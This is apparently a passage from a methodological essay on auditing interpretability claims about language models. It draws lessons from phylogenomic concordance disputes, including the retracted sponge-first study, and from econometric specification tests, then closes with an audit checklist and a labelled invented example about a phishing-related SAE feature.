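Modern studies often join hundreds of genes into one long table. Sharma and Kumar (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Confidence Limits for Phylogenomic Inference of Organismal Relationships*, warn that the standard bootstrap can then give very high support to wrong clades, because it ignores differences in signal between genes. Biologists therefore also report concordance factors. The gene concordance factor of a branch is the percentage of single-gene trees that contain it, counting only genes sampled from enough species to test it. The site concordance factor is the percentage of informative positions that support the branch over its two nearest alternatives. With no signal, the branch and its two alternatives should each get about a third of the positions.

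These measures can differ greatly from bootstrap support. Calonje, Clugston and Coiro (2026), in *A comprehensive phylogenomic framework for cycads (Cycadales)*, built a tree from 1,409 genes and 346 samples of cycads, a group of seed plants. About 70% of the branches had at least 95% support. The median support was 100%, but the median gene concordance factor was 3.2%.

The tree may still be right. Suppose one gene in 20 contains a single character that supports a clade, and no character in any gene contradicts it. At most about 5% of the gene trees will show the clade. But the joined table has about 70 characters that support the clade, so by Felsenstein's calculation the clade's support is 1 − e^(−70), or practically 100%.

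The cycad genes appear to be weak in this way. They average only 292 amino acids, and a single gene would have to resolve 344 branches. For the average branch, 89.0% of the gene trees didn't keep the surrounding groups of species together, so they supported neither the branch nor its two closest alternatives. Another 1.6% supported one alternative and 1.7% the other, which leaves about 7.7% for the branch itself. If the genes had strongly supported a different tree, one of the alternatives should have had more support.

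Some branches remain doubtful despite high bootstrap support. The position of *Bowenia*, a genus of Australian cycads, had a gene concordance factor of 11.6%, well above the median, but its site concordance factor was 33.8%, almost exactly the value expected by chance. Two other recent studies placed the genus in the same position, while an earlier one placed it elsewhere.

Low concordance can also reflect real differences between genes. When species split in quick succession, they can inherit different versions of a gene from a varied ancestral population, so the gene's history can differ from the species' history. Calonje and colleagues cite a study of another cycad genus, *Dioon*, which attributed its low concordance partly to this process. An analyst who finds low concordance therefore has to check whether the genes contain too little information or support different trees. The same distinction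 would be useful for circuits that differ between subsets of prompts, since a subset may be too small to identify any circuit.

### Trees grown in the laboratory

Like researchers who plant mechanisms in AI models, biologists have created some evolutionary trees whose true shape they know. A Macmillan biology textbook describes an experiment with bacteriophage T7, a virus that infects bacteria. Researchers split one culture into separate lineages and grew them with a chemical that increases the mutation rate. They knew the true tree because they had made the splits, so they could compare it with the trees that different methods produced from the viruses at the end.

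Sousa (2008) later grew another T7 tree with an asymmetric shape. The 70% rule applies to symmetric trees, so a method that passes on a symmetric tree might still fail on a more natural, asymmetric one.

Laboratory trees can also test claims about ancestors. In *An experimental phylogeny to benchmark ancestral sequence reconstruction*, Randall, Radford and colleagues (2016) started with the gene for a red fluorescent protein and copied it repeatedly with random mutations. They kept one mutant from each round, or two when they wanted a fork. The tree had 19 tips and 17 known ancestors. The researchers gave five reconstruction procedures the tip sequences and the correct tree, so the experiment tested the inferred ancestors, not the branching.

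All five procedures inferred about 98% of the amino acids correctly, but they all concluded that one green ancestor was red. A mutation had turned the protein from red to green shortly before this ancestor, and another soon reversed it on one of the branches leading away. The procedures used different statistical methods, but the sequences at the tips contained too little trace of the brief change for any of them to recover it.

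A small difference in which amino acids were wrong also had large effects. One procedure made 71 errors when it allowed mutation rates to vary between positions and 72 when it didn't. But when the researchers made the inferred proteins, the proteins' brightness differed from that of the true ancestors by 42% with variable rates and 51% without. Sequence accuracy hardly distinguished the two versions, just as explained variance can miss differences between SAEs.

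A method's failure on a laboratory tree is more informative than its success, as with planted circuits. The trees are small, young and simple, and the fluorescent protein tree had no duplicated or lost genes, so a method that works on them may still fail to recover splits from hundreds of millions of years ago.

### Sponges or comb jellies

For more than a century, most biologists thought that sponges were the first lineage to branch off from other animals. Sponges have no nerves or muscles, so the tree implied a simple history in which animals gained these tissues later. In 2008 Casey Dunn and colleagues built a tree that put comb jellies first instead. Comb jellies are swimming predators with nerves and muscles, so this tree would mean that either these tissues evolved more than once or sponges lost them.

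Dozens of studies have since supported one side or the other. Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* explains why the question is hard. The first two splits may have been less than five million years apart, which left little time for informative changes to accumulate, and some 600 million years of later evolution have obscured those changes. A 2021 analysis found that the answer can depend on the choice of outgroup and on assumptions about how sequences evolve. Feuda, Dohrmann and colleagues (2017) argued that comb jellies come first only when the model fits the data poorly, which would make the result an artefact.

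In November 2025, Steenwyk and King tried to settle the matter by using only genes with a consistent signal (*Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree*). They scored every gene in two ways. For the first score, they compared how probable the gene's sequences were under each of the two trees. For the second, they broke the gene's own tree into sets of four species, called quartets, and counted how many matched each hypothesis. They kept a gene only if both scores favoured the same hypothesis, then tested whether more of these genes supported sponges or comb jellies.

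Steenwyk and King ran 785 tests on new data and ten published datasets. Of these, 490 (62%) supported sponges having branched first, none supported comb jellies, and 295 were inconclusive. According to Nautilus' *Fierce Debate About Earth's First Animal Heats Up* (2025), Steenwyk had expected the result to be comb jellies and King had expected sponges.

The result looked robust to nearly every choice an analyst could make. But the tests could share an error, because they reused many of the same genes and species and all depended on the same scoring procedure.

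Dunn, Zhou and colleagues, in *Response to Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges*, found several problems. They focused on a version of the new dataset with 869 genes. Under the original scoring, 82 of those genes consistently favored sponges and 6 consistently favored comb jellies. But when they built a tree from just the 82 "sponge" genes, it strongly supported comb jellies.

They next looked for genes that couldn't support either side, which in effect were a null control. A gene can help show which lineage branched off first only if its data include at least one sponge, one comb jelly, one other animal and one species from outside the animals. Of the 869 genes, 56 lacked comb jellies, outside species or both, but the original procedure had counted 45 of these 56 as consistent evidence that sponges branched off first.

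One cause was the way the procedure scored quartets. Its reference tree for the sponge-first hypothesis merged comb jellies and all other animals into a single group with no internal structure. Its tree for the comb-jelly-first hypothesis merged sponges with the other animals instead. A quartet of two sponges and two other animals contains no information about which lineage came first, but it could match the sponge-first tree and never the comb-jelly-first tree. Quartets with two comb jellies had the opposite bias, but there were fewer of them because the dataset had 29 sponges, which form 406 pairs, and only 13 comb jellies, which form 78.

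The other score contained a separate mistake. The software needed two fully resolved trees, but Steenwyk and King had given it trees in which many branches were still merged. The resulting differences in log-likelihood ran into the thousands, whereas differences for single genes are usually below 10. A reader could recognize such large differences as a warning without knowing the true tree.

Requiring two scores to agree did not protect against these errors. If one score favours sponges for 90 of 100 genes regardless of what the genes contain, and the other is no better than a coin toss, they will agree on about 45 genes for sponges and 5 for comb jellies. The filter will then produce a nine-to-one consensus from no evidence. The real errors were more complicated, since only 88 of the 869 genes passed the filter, but the example shows that a bias in one score can remain even when a second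 score has to agree.

After correcting both scores, Dunn and colleagues counted 370 consistent genes for comb jellies and 174 for sponges. Uninformative genes also affected some older datasets. In one, the original scoring favoured sponges by 51 genes to 8. Removing the uninformative genes reduced the margin to 14 against 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Steenwyk and King accepted the criticism and asked to withdraw the paper. "We definitely screwed up," King told Scientific American. The journal Science retracted it on 5 February 2026. *Retraction* (Thorp, 2026), the journal's notice, lists two faults: the imbalance between sponges and comb jellies, which biased one of the scores, and the merged branches, which the software couldn't handle properly.

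The correction removes this study's evidence for sponges. It provides weaker evidence for comb jellies, because the new count still depends on a model of how sequences change. If long-branch attraction affects most genes in the same direction, a large majority of them will support the wrong tree.

Evidence that doesn't depend on such a model would therefore be especially valuable. In 2023 Darrin Schultz and colleagues compared the positions of genes on chromosomes. Suppose two groups of genes are on separate chromosomes in comb jellies and in single-celled relatives of animals, but on the same chromosome in sponges and other animals. The simplest explanation is that the two chromosomes fused once, after comb jellies branched off. If the genes from the two chromosomes then mixed, later rearrangements would be very unlikely to separate them again. Schultz and colleagues found several patterns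 of this kind and concluded that comb jellies branched off first.

Copley (2025), in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, challenged the 2023 study's statistics. The study had shuffled each species' genes independently to estimate how often genes would share chromosomes by chance. But related animals have similar chromosomes because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Copley illustrated the problem by adding an exact copy of one species to a dataset. The copy contained no new evidence, yet shuffling it independently made chance matches rarer and the real ones seem more significant.

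Copley instead treated each combination of animal chromosomes as a unit and compared it with the chromosomes of a single-celled relative. One combination had 27 matching genes in that relative, 15 of them on a single chromosome. That chromosome held 182 of the 1,874 genes in the comparison, so we would expect 2.6 of the 27 to be there by chance. The probability of 15 or more being there by chance is about 2 in a billion, before correction for multiple tests.

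Copley could confirm both of the gene groups needed for only two of the five proposed fusions when using one single-celled relative as the outgroup, and for three of four when using another. The two fusions that passed this check with both outgroups show little mixing in the sponge, so they would be easier to reverse than fully mixed ones. Copley also pointed out that in one of the 2023 study's controls, some shuffled data supported comb jellies branching first, and none supported sponges branching first. Part of the signal may therefore come from something other than gene order, such as the number of chromosomes.

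These objections weaken the chromosome evidence but don't turn it into evidence for sponges, and Schultz stands by the study. According to *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*, a 2026 review, the debate is no closer to an end than when it began. Very few sponge or comb jelly species have had their genomes sequenced. Antonis Rokas, a biologist who worked on the 2021 analysis, thinks the field has relied too much on elaborate models and too little on new data.

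## How econometrics tests causal estimates

New genomes may eventually settle a disputed branch of the tree of life, but no new data can reveal what someone who took a training course would have earned without it. Let *Y*(1) be a person's earnings with the course and *Y*(0) their earnings without it. The causal effect is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), and only one of the two ever happens. Averaging over many people doesn't remove the problem:

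average effect on participants = participants' average *Y*(1) − participants' average *Y*(0)

Nobody observes the last term, but in a randomised trial, a control group chosen by chance provides a fair estimate of it. In observational data, people choose whether to enrol, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

Economists often compare participants with non-participants of the same age, schooling and past earnings. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) distinguishes the statistical estimand from the causal estimand. The statistical estimand is the difference in earnings after adjusting for recorded characteristics, and enough data will determine it. It equals the causal estimand only under unconfoundedness, the assumption that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who enrol would have earned the same on average without the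 course as those who don't. Economists can test this assumption only indirectly because participants' *Y*(0), their earnings without the course, is missing.

### Overidentification tests

One way around unconfoundedness is to find an instrument, a variable that changes who takes the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. Distance from a training centre might be one, if people who live nearby enrol more often. With *z* for the instrument, *x* for the treatment, *y* for the outcome and *u* for everything else that affects the outcome, the estimate in a large sample is:

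cov(*z*, *y*) / cov(*z*, *x*) = true effect + cov(*z*, *u*) / cov(*z*, *x*)

The last term is the bias. It is zero if the instrument is valid, but *u* is unobserved, so an economist with only one instrument has no way to check. A second instrument gives a second estimate of the same effect, and the Sargan–Hansen test measures whether the two are compatible. The documentation for PyBLP, a software package, gives the statistic as:

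*J* = *N* × *ḡ*′*Wḡ*

Here *N* is the number of observations, and *ḡ* lists the average product of each instrument with the residual, which is the part of the outcome the fitted model leaves unexplained. *W* weights these averages by their precision. If the instruments are valid, they are uncorrelated with *u*, so the averages should all be near zero and *J* follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. Croissant's *Hansen–Sargan Test of Overidentifying Restrictions* gives the degrees of freedom as the number of zero-correlation conditions minus the number of coefficients. Two instruments and one effect leave one degree of freedom, and the test rejects at the 5% level if *J* exceeds 3.84. In this case *J* is approximately the squared difference between the two estimates, divided by the variance of that difference.

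Suppose the true effect is $1,000 a year, and the instruments are distance from the training centre and distance from the bus route that serves it. Both are also related to the number of nearby jobs, which biases each estimate upward by $500. Both estimates are therefore $1,500, so *J* is close to zero and the test passes. A larger sample doesn't remove this shared error, because both estimates converge on the same wrong number.

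Now suppose only the first instrument is biased, so the estimates are 1.5 and 1. If the difference has a standard error of 0.15, *J* is (0.5/0.15)² = 11.1 and the test rejects. But the test can't identify which instrument is biased. The data would look the same if the true effect were 1.5 and only the second instrument were biased, or if the effect were 2 and both instruments were biased. Both instruments could also be valid, if they draw different people into training and the course helps those people by different amounts.

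Kiviet and Kripfganz (2021), in *Instrument approval by the Sargan test and its consequences for coefficient estimation*, proved that the test has no power when the ratio of invalidity to strength is the same for both instruments:

corr(*z*₁, *u*) / corr(*z*₁, *x*) = corr(*z*₂, *u*) / corr(*z*₂, *x*)

The ratios don't have to match exactly for the test to miss the bias. In simulations with 250 observations, ratios of 0.33 and 0.5 badly biased the estimates, but the test rejected hardly more often than with valid instruments.

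Kiviet and Kripfganz also simulated one valid and one seriously invalid instrument. When the valid one was relatively weak and the invalid one strong, the test detected the problem less than about 60% of the time at the 5% level. Valid instruments pass 95% of the time at that level, so a pass was at most about 0.95/0.4 = 2.4 times as likely with valid instruments as with the invalid pair. Kiviet and Kripfganz suggest accepting instruments only if the p-value is above 50%. Half of all valid sets of instruments then fail, but the test detected at least 90% of the seriously invalid cases, which raises the ratio to at least 0.5/0.1 = 5.

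A rejection can also be misleading. *Overidentification testing with weak instruments and heteroskedasticity* (2025) simulated instruments that barely affect the treatment, with errors whose variance depends on the instruments. The *J* test rejected valid instruments far too often when the treatment was strongly correlated with *u*.

### Hausman's specification test

Jerry Hausman's test of 1978 compares two estimates that need different assumptions. One is precise but correct only under a strong assumption, such as an ordinary regression that needs the treatment to be unrelated to *u*. The other is less precise but doesn't need that assumption, such as an estimate from an instrument. If *b*₁ is the precise estimate and *b*₂ the other:

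*H* = (*b*₂ − *b*₁)² / (Var(*b*₂) − Var(*b*₁))

The variances subtract because an efficient estimate is uncorrelated with its difference from the other estimate when the strong assumption holds. For a single coefficient, the 5% threshold is again 3.84.

Suppose the regression gives 1.30 with a standard error of 0.05, and the instrument gives 1.00 with a standard error of 0.13. Then *H* is 0.09/(0.0169 − 0.0025) = 6.25, so the test rejects the regression. If the instrument's standard error were 0.40, *H* would be only 0.57. The regression would pass, even though the estimates are just as far apart, because the instrument's estimate would be too imprecise to show a difference.

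The test also depends on the instrument being valid. If both estimates have a bias of 0.3, they agree and the regression passes. If only the instrumental-variable estimate is biased, the test rejects a correct regression.

### Placebo outcomes and earlier trends

A placebo test repeats the analysis on an outcome that the treatment can't have affected. For example, a course that began in 1976 can't have changed earnings in 1975. If the analysis shows an "effect" on 1975 earnings, the people who took the course already differed from the comparison group in some way the adjustment missed. The test is informative only if whatever would bias the later comparison also affects the placebo outcome.

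Difference-in-differences allows the groups to start from different levels. If participants' average earnings rise from $10,000 to $14,000 while non-participants' rise from $12,000 to $15,000, the estimated effect of the course is $4,000 − $3,000 = $1,000. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the course both groups' average earnings would have risen by the same amount. Economists usually check whether the trends were parallel in the years before the course, often with an event-study plot, which shows the estimated difference for each year.

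How directly this tests the assumption depends on which periods the assumption covers. *The role of parallel trends in event study settings* (2020) points out that some versions cover every period, so a difference in trends before treatment contradicts them. Other versions cover only the periods after treatment, so such a difference is at best placebo evidence.

*Pre-test with Caution* (Roth 2022) examined how well these tests work in practice. Roth searched three leading journals and found 70 papers with event-study plots, 12 of which were suitable for detailed analysis. For each of the 12, Roth calculated how steep a linear difference in trends would have to be for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The bias from such a difference was often about as large as the paper's estimated effect and sometimes larger. In the most extreme case, a difference that the test would miss half the time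 caused a bias larger than the estimated effect, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

Keeping only the results that pass a test for earlier trends can make the bias worse. Suppose a study has one estimate from before treatment and one from after, equally precise and both measured against the last year before treatment. A chance error in that year moves both estimates in the same direction, which under simple assumptions gives them a correlation of 0.5. Suppose also that the true effect is zero, but a linear trend shifts the earlier estimate by −1.96 standard errors and the later one by +1.96. Testing whether the earlier estimate differs from zero at the 5% level then detects the trend half the time. In the samples that pass, chance error raises the earlier estimate towards zero by an average of 0.80 standard errors. Because of the correlation, it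 also raises the later estimate by half as much on average, so the bias grows from 1.96 to 2.36 standard errors.

In most of the 12 papers in Roth's sample, selecting on the test for parallel trends made the bias worse, by as much as 103% for the first period after treatment. If the trends really are parallel, selecting on a two-sided test adds no bias. The sample contains only published papers, and journals may favour those whose tests had too little power to find a problem.

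Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, reply that testing also removes many bad studies. Let *θ* be the share of studies with diverging trends, *π* the probability that the test rejects them, and *α* the probability that it rejects a study with parallel trends. If *δ* is the bias from diverging trends and *δ*ₛ the bias among such studies that pass, testing reduces the average bias when:

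|*δ*ₛ| × (1 − *π*) / [(1 − *π*)*θ* + (1 − *α*)(1 − *θ*)] < *δ*

In the example above, *δ* is 1.96, *δ*ₛ is 2.36 and *π* is 0.5. With *α* at 0.05 and half of all studies biased, testing lowers the average bias from 0.98 to 0.81 standard errors. If nine in ten are biased, testing raises it from 1.76 to 1.95, so the test is least useful in a field where most studies are biased.

Abadie and colleagues also measured error rates in simulations modelled on data about American divorce laws. Trends diverged in half the simulated studies, steeply enough for the standard test to detect the divergence half the time. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much passing the test should raise the odds that trends are parallel.

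| Version of the test | Rejects parallel trends | Rejects diverging trends | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, corrected for multiple testing | 14.6% | 50.0% | 1.7 |
| Without the correction | 42.9% | 76.4% | 2.4 |
| Bootstrap | 4.9% | 31.0% | 1.4 |

All three tests were meant to reject parallel trends 5% of the time when the assumption holds. Only the bootstrap did so, and passing it is the least informative of the three. Abadie and colleagues conclude that testing is still worthwhile, though it can't guarantee a valid result. These ratios support a modest version of that conclusion, since even a ratio of 2.4 raises a probability of 50% only to 71%.

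More data helps somewhat. In the simulations in *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a test with 1,000 units detected a divergence of 0.05 standard deviations per period 63% of the time. The estimates that passed the test still included too many false positives, especially when the divergence was small.

Another remedy is to presume that the groups' earlier trends differed unless the data show that any difference was negligible. Under this approach, used in *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023), a small, noisy dataset fails instead of passing. Applied to data from a 2004 study of policing and car theft, it cast doubt on effects where the usual tests had not. But as *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) notes, even a conclusive result about the years before treatment can't rule out a divergence afterwards.

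Roth recommends calculating the test's power against plausible trends and considering methods that don't depend on passing it. One such method assumes that the later divergence is at most some multiple of the earlier one, then calculates how large that multiple must be before the conclusion fails. Economists also have to know how their software draws the plot. Roth warns in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (2024) that the rules for reading older plots don't apply to plots from newer estimators. Some of these estimators calculate the points before treatment differently from those after it, so a steady trend can look like a sudden jump at the moment of treatment.

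### LaLonde's comparison with a randomised trial

In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme gave temporary jobs to people with poor employment prospects and chose the participants at random from qualified applicants. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, used the trial as a benchmark. It had raised annual earnings by $851 for women on welfare and by $886 for men, in 1982 dollars. LaLonde then set aside the randomised control group, replaced it with people from two national surveys, the PSID and the CPS, and applied the standard methods of the time. These are some of the estimates for men:

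| Comparison group | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted for all recorded variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised controls | $798 | $847 | $662 |
| PSID, all | −$8,067 | $425 | −$1,228 |
| PSID, not working in 1976 | −$3,482 | $484 | −$792 |
| PSID, not working in 1975 or 1976 | −$509 | $242 | $397 |
| CPS, all | −$4,416 | $1,714 | −$805 |
| CPS, not working in 1976 | −$1,675 | $226 | −$319 |
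| CPS, not working in 1976 and poor | $224 | −$1,637 | $1,466 |

With randomised controls, the estimates barely depend on the method. With the other comparison groups, they range from a large loss to a gain of nearly twice the benchmark. Even without the trial, an economist would at least have seen from this spread that something was wrong.

These checks did not reveal the bias from one comparison group for women. The group consisted of 118 women from the PSID who had received welfare in 1975 and were not working when surveyed in 1976. Their 1975 earnings were within $100 of the participants', before and after adjustment, so the group passed the placebo test. The estimates from seven methods were also close together, ranging from $2,915 to $3,145, but all were more than $2,000 too high.

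The placebo test missed the bias because the groups diverged later. Between 1975 and 1979, average earnings rose by $2,942 among the randomised controls but by only $665 among the comparison women. That gap of $2,277 is about the size of the bias, and no test on 1975 earnings could have revealed it. The placebo comparison had a standard error of about $200, so it would probably have detected a difference a third as large as the eventual bias, and low power therefore doesn't explain the failure.

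The placebo test also rejected an estimate that was nearly right. With another comparison group of women, the estimate was $870, only $19 from the benchmark, but the two groups' adjusted earnings had differed by about $1,500 before the programme began. LaLonde thought few economists would have reported that estimate. Leaving it out would have been right, because nothing in the observational data indicated that the error was small.

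### The dispute and its reassessment

Researchers have argued over these results for four decades. According to Imbens and Xu, James Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that specification tests could rule out the worst estimates. The tests still left many estimates that fitted the data well but depended on different assumptions.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more optimistic conclusion, with estimates close to the trial's. They used the propensity score, the probability that someone with given characteristics is in the programme, to find survey respondents who resembled the participants. But they restricted the sample to men with recorded earnings for 1974, which kept only 62% of LaLonde's treated men and raised the benchmark from $886 to $1,794. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later found that similar methods did not recover the benchmark in LaLonde's original sample.

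Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data with about ten methods, several of which use machine learning. They first trimmed the samples to ensure overlap, meaning every participant had comparable people in the other group. Using Dehejia and Wahba's participants and the CPS, the trimmed estimates all centred on the experimental benchmark of $1,911. With the PSID, the methods also agreed more closely after trimming, but every estimate was negative and the benchmark was $306. The standard errors were too large to rule out chance as the reason for the gap.

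Trimming improved agreement in both datasets because, once the groups overlap, the estimates depend less on each method's assumptions about people with no close counterpart in the other group. But every method adjusted for the same ten variables, so if an eleventh matters, none of them accounts for it. Their agreement is therefore good evidence about the statistical estimand but almost no evidence about unconfoundedness.

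Imbens and Xu tested unconfoundedness by using 1975 earnings as a placebo outcome. Every method estimated a large negative effect in both datasets, including the CPS data that had closely reproduced the benchmark. These estimates remained statistically significant after trimming. They don't prove that the main CPS estimates are biased, because the main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings and employment, which the placebo test has to leave out. Adjusting for those two variables might remove the remaining difference, but without the trial, an economist would have had no good reason to believe that it did.

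A study of lottery winners recorded six years of earnings before each win, whereas LaLonde had only one earlier year. With several earlier years, an economist can use some for adjustment and keep others for testing. The lottery study's placebo tests strongly supported unconfoundedness.

### Whether the estimate survives other choices

The spread of LaLonde's estimates supported Edward Leamer's 1983 argument that economists should report the range of conclusions that different models produce. In Leamer's extreme bounds analysis, the economist decides which control variables are essential and which are doubtful, tries combinations of the doubtful ones, and reports the highest and lowest estimates. Trying every subset of ten doubtful controls takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regressions.

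Critics consider the method too pessimistic because a single foolish regression can widen the bounds, but it can also be too optimistic when the bounds are narrow. If we treat LaLonde's estimates as rough bounds, those for men in the table run from −$8,067 to $1,714, and we would correctly conclude that the data don't settle the question. For the 118 PSID women, they run from $2,915 to $3,145, and the true effect is far outside that range.

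A specification curve plots the estimates from every combination of defensible analytic choices, from lowest to highest, with the choices marked below. For example, three definitions of earnings, four sets of controls and two samples make 24 specifications. If 22 of them give a positive effect, that is much weaker evidence than 22 separate studies would be, because they all reuse the same people. One solution is to shuffle the treatment labels at random many times, redraw the curve each time, and count how often chance produces a curve as favourable as the real one. This accounts for the shared data, but it doesn't detect a bias common to all 24 specifications.

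Estimates can also look similar just because they are imprecise. *Robustness?* (Jaeger, 2026) proposes two statistics that account for how estimates from the same data vary together: a p-value for whether the estimates are equal, and the smallest margin within which the data show them to be equivalent. Suppose two specifications give 0.50 and 0.54. If their difference has a standard error of 0.30, the data are compatible with a true gap of about half a unit, so calling the result robust would be premature. If the standard error is 0.01, the gap is small but real.

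Jaeger's method confirmed some claims of robustness in five prominent papers and showed that, for others, the estimates appeared to agree because they were imprecise. In a survey, expert economists agreed with the method in clear cases but often disagreed with it in intermediate ones, where the spread of the estimates alone is a poor guide to robustness.

### Why a stable coefficient may be wrong

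In *Robustness checks and robustness tests in applied economics*, Lu and White (2014) argue that robustness checks, as economists commonly run them, provide neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that an estimate is valid. Such checks are widespread. In *Exogeneity and Robustness*, Chen and Pearl (2015) cite a survey of three leading journals in which 75% of papers published in 2012 included checks of how results changed with different controls.

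An estimate can stay stable as controls are added and still be biased, because the controls may have nothing to do with the source of the bias. Suppose training raises earnings by 1 unit, but the estimate is 1.5 because participants are also more ambitious. Controlling for birth month and eye colour will leave the estimate at 1.5.

It isn't necessary because some controls change a correct estimate. Let earnings be *Y* = *D* + *U*, where *D* is training and *U* is unrelated to it, so a regression of *Y* on *D* correctly gives 1. Now add spending as a control, where spending is *S* = *Y* + *E* and *E* is random. If *D*, *U* and *E* are independent and have equal variances, the regression becomes:

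*Y* = 0.5*D* + 0.5*S* + residual

Controlling for spending lowers the coefficient on training from 1 to 0.5, although the original estimate was right. Spending is a consequence of earnings, so holding it constant removes part of the effect from the estimate.

Chen and Pearl suggest drawing a diagram of what causes what before choosing the controls. Adding a control is an informative check if the diagram implies that the estimate should be correct both with and without it, because a change in the estimate is then evidence against the diagram. Lu and White similarly propose a Hausman-type test on carefully chosen sets of controls. Both approaches require the economist to defend assumptions that the data can't fully test, but they give a failed check a definite meaning.

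Oster (2016), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, adds that a stable coefficient means little unless the controls explain a substantial part of the outcome. The relevant measure is *R*², the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains. In a simplified form of Oster's adjustment, *b*₀ and *R*₀ are the coefficient and *R*² without controls, and *b*₁ and *R*₁ are those with controls:

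adjusted effect ≈ *b*₁ − *δ*(*b*₀ − *b*₁)(*R*max − *R*₁) / (*R*₁ − *R*₀)

*R*max is the *R*² that a regression with every relevant variable would have. *δ* is the strength of selection on unrecorded variables relative to selection on recorded ones, so a *δ* of 1 means both kinds of selection are equally strong.

Suppose adding controls lowers the coefficient from 1.6 to 1.5, with *δ* at 1 and *R*max at 0.6. If *R*² rises from 0.10 to 0.50, the adjusted effect is 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.1/0.4 = 1.475. If *R*² rises only to 0.12, it is 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.48/0.02 = −0.9. The coefficient falls by 0.1 in both cases, but in the second the controls explain too little of the variation in the outcome to test for omitted-variable bias.

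The answer depends heavily on *R*max, which nobody observes. A common choice is 1.3 times *R*₁, which in the second case is 0.156 and gives an adjusted effect of 1.32 instead of −0.9. The method also assumes that the recorded variables are informative about the unrecorded ones. It is most useful for calculating how strong hidden selection must be to eliminate an effect, which gives critics a specific number to dispute.

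### Giving the same data to many teams

An economist working alone can vary only the choices they think of. For *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025), Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues asked 146 research teams to estimate the same policy effect three times, first with few constraints, then with a prescribed research design, and finally with both that design and pre-cleaned data from the organisers.

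When the design was prescribed, the interquartile range of the estimates, which covers the middle half of them, rose slightly to 4.0 percentage points. Huntington-Klein and colleagues attribute this mostly to teams that didn't follow the design exactly. With cleaned data, the range fell to 2.4 points. The interquartile range of the sample sizes fell from 295,187 observations in the first stage to 29,144 in the second, and cleaning the data removed practically all of the remaining difference in the third.

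Ordinary robustness checks usually start from cleaned data, so they miss much of this variation. The teams also agreed more when they were given cleaned data, but their estimates were not necessarily more accurate, because any mistake in the cleaning would have affected all 146 of them. An interpretability team that wants a second opinion on a circuit would learn more if colleagues wrote their own prompts and chose their own filters than if they received a finished dataset.

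## Combining the checks in one audit

Rebuilding a dataset from scratch takes colleagues a lot of time, so it makes sense to save this for claims that have survived quicker checks. The order below suits most SAE and circuit analyses.

| Step | Stop if | Narrow the claim if | What the analyst can say after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and the estimand | No possible result would count against the claim, or the metric measures something else | The planned tests cover only part of it | The claim is testable |
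| 2. Read the statistics | A layer that the claim depends on has collapsed | Reconstruction is poor on some of the relevant prompts | The SAE or transcoder has no obvious fault |
| 3. Run a null control | The control scores about as well as the real analysis | Only some layers or measures beat the control | The result depends on whatever the control removed |
| 4. Repeat the analysis | Reruns give incompatible answers | Only some components, or only a shared subspace, reappear | The result survives changes to the choices that varied |
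| 5. Compare methods | A method with the same estimand contradicts the claim, and nobody can explain why | The methods agree on only part of the claim | The result doesn't depend on one method's particular weaknesses |
| 6. Test transfer | The predicted effect doesn't occur in the original model | It occurs there but not with new prompts, seeds or models | The intervention has this effect in the settings tested |

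Stopping the audit means withdrawing the claim for now. The claim may still be true, and the analyst can repair the analysis and start again, preferably with new prompts.

A hypothetical medical example shows why an audit should check the estimand first. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, imagine a study in which researchers claim to have found the components a model uses to flag possible heart attacks. The auditors approve the study's prompts and baselines and reproduce its main results with new seeds. They don't notice until the eighth step that the researchers scored components only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors score the gap between "urgent" and "non urgent" instead, several components have no effect or the opposite effect.

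The two measures can diverge. If patching raises the probability of each label from 20% to 30% by making other words less likely, the study's measure improves but the model is no closer to choosing "urgent". The auditors could have spotted this mismatch before running anything.

If any failure ends the audit, the later steps take the least time on average when they start with the check that takes the least time relative to its chance of stopping the audit. Suppose a null control takes 12 hours of computing and stops 60% of audits, while retraining an SAE with five new seeds takes 60 hours and stops 30%. Running the null control first takes 12 + 0.4 × 60 = 36 hours on average, and running it second takes 60 + 0.7 × 12, or about 68. For circuits, reruns may be quick enough to reverse the order. An intervention in the original model is worth trying once right after step 1, on prompts the analyst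 has already used, because it takes only seconds.

### An invented audit

This example and its numbers are invented. A company uses a language model to sort email, and an analyst finds that SAE feature 2,208 in layer 14 is active on phishing emails.

An analyst claims that feature 2,208 detects attempts to deceive the reader and that the model relies on it when labeling an email "suspicious". The analyst estimates the average fall in the log-odds of "suspicious" over "safe" when the feature is set to zero, on emails the search did not use, and sets a minimum fall of 0.5 before testing. Four of the team's last 20 claims of this kind held up, so the prior probability is 0.2.

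**Statistics.** The layer 14 SAE has an L0 of 70 and 8% dead features, similar to the SAEs on neighbouring layers. Its explained variance is 0.86 on general text and 0.84 on phishing emails. The probability stays at 0.2 because the team's wrong claims also came from SAEs with normal statistics.

**Null control.** The analyst runs the same search on 99 properties unrelated to deception, such as whether an email mentions a weekday, and removes the selected feature each time. Removing feature 2,208 lowers the log-odds by 1.3. None of the other 99 removals has as large an effect, so the p-value is 1/100.

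In the repetition check, four of five SAEs trained with new seeds contain a matching feature. In the fifth, two features together span the same direction, so the analyst stops calling the feature a basic unit of the model and makes the claim about the direction instead.

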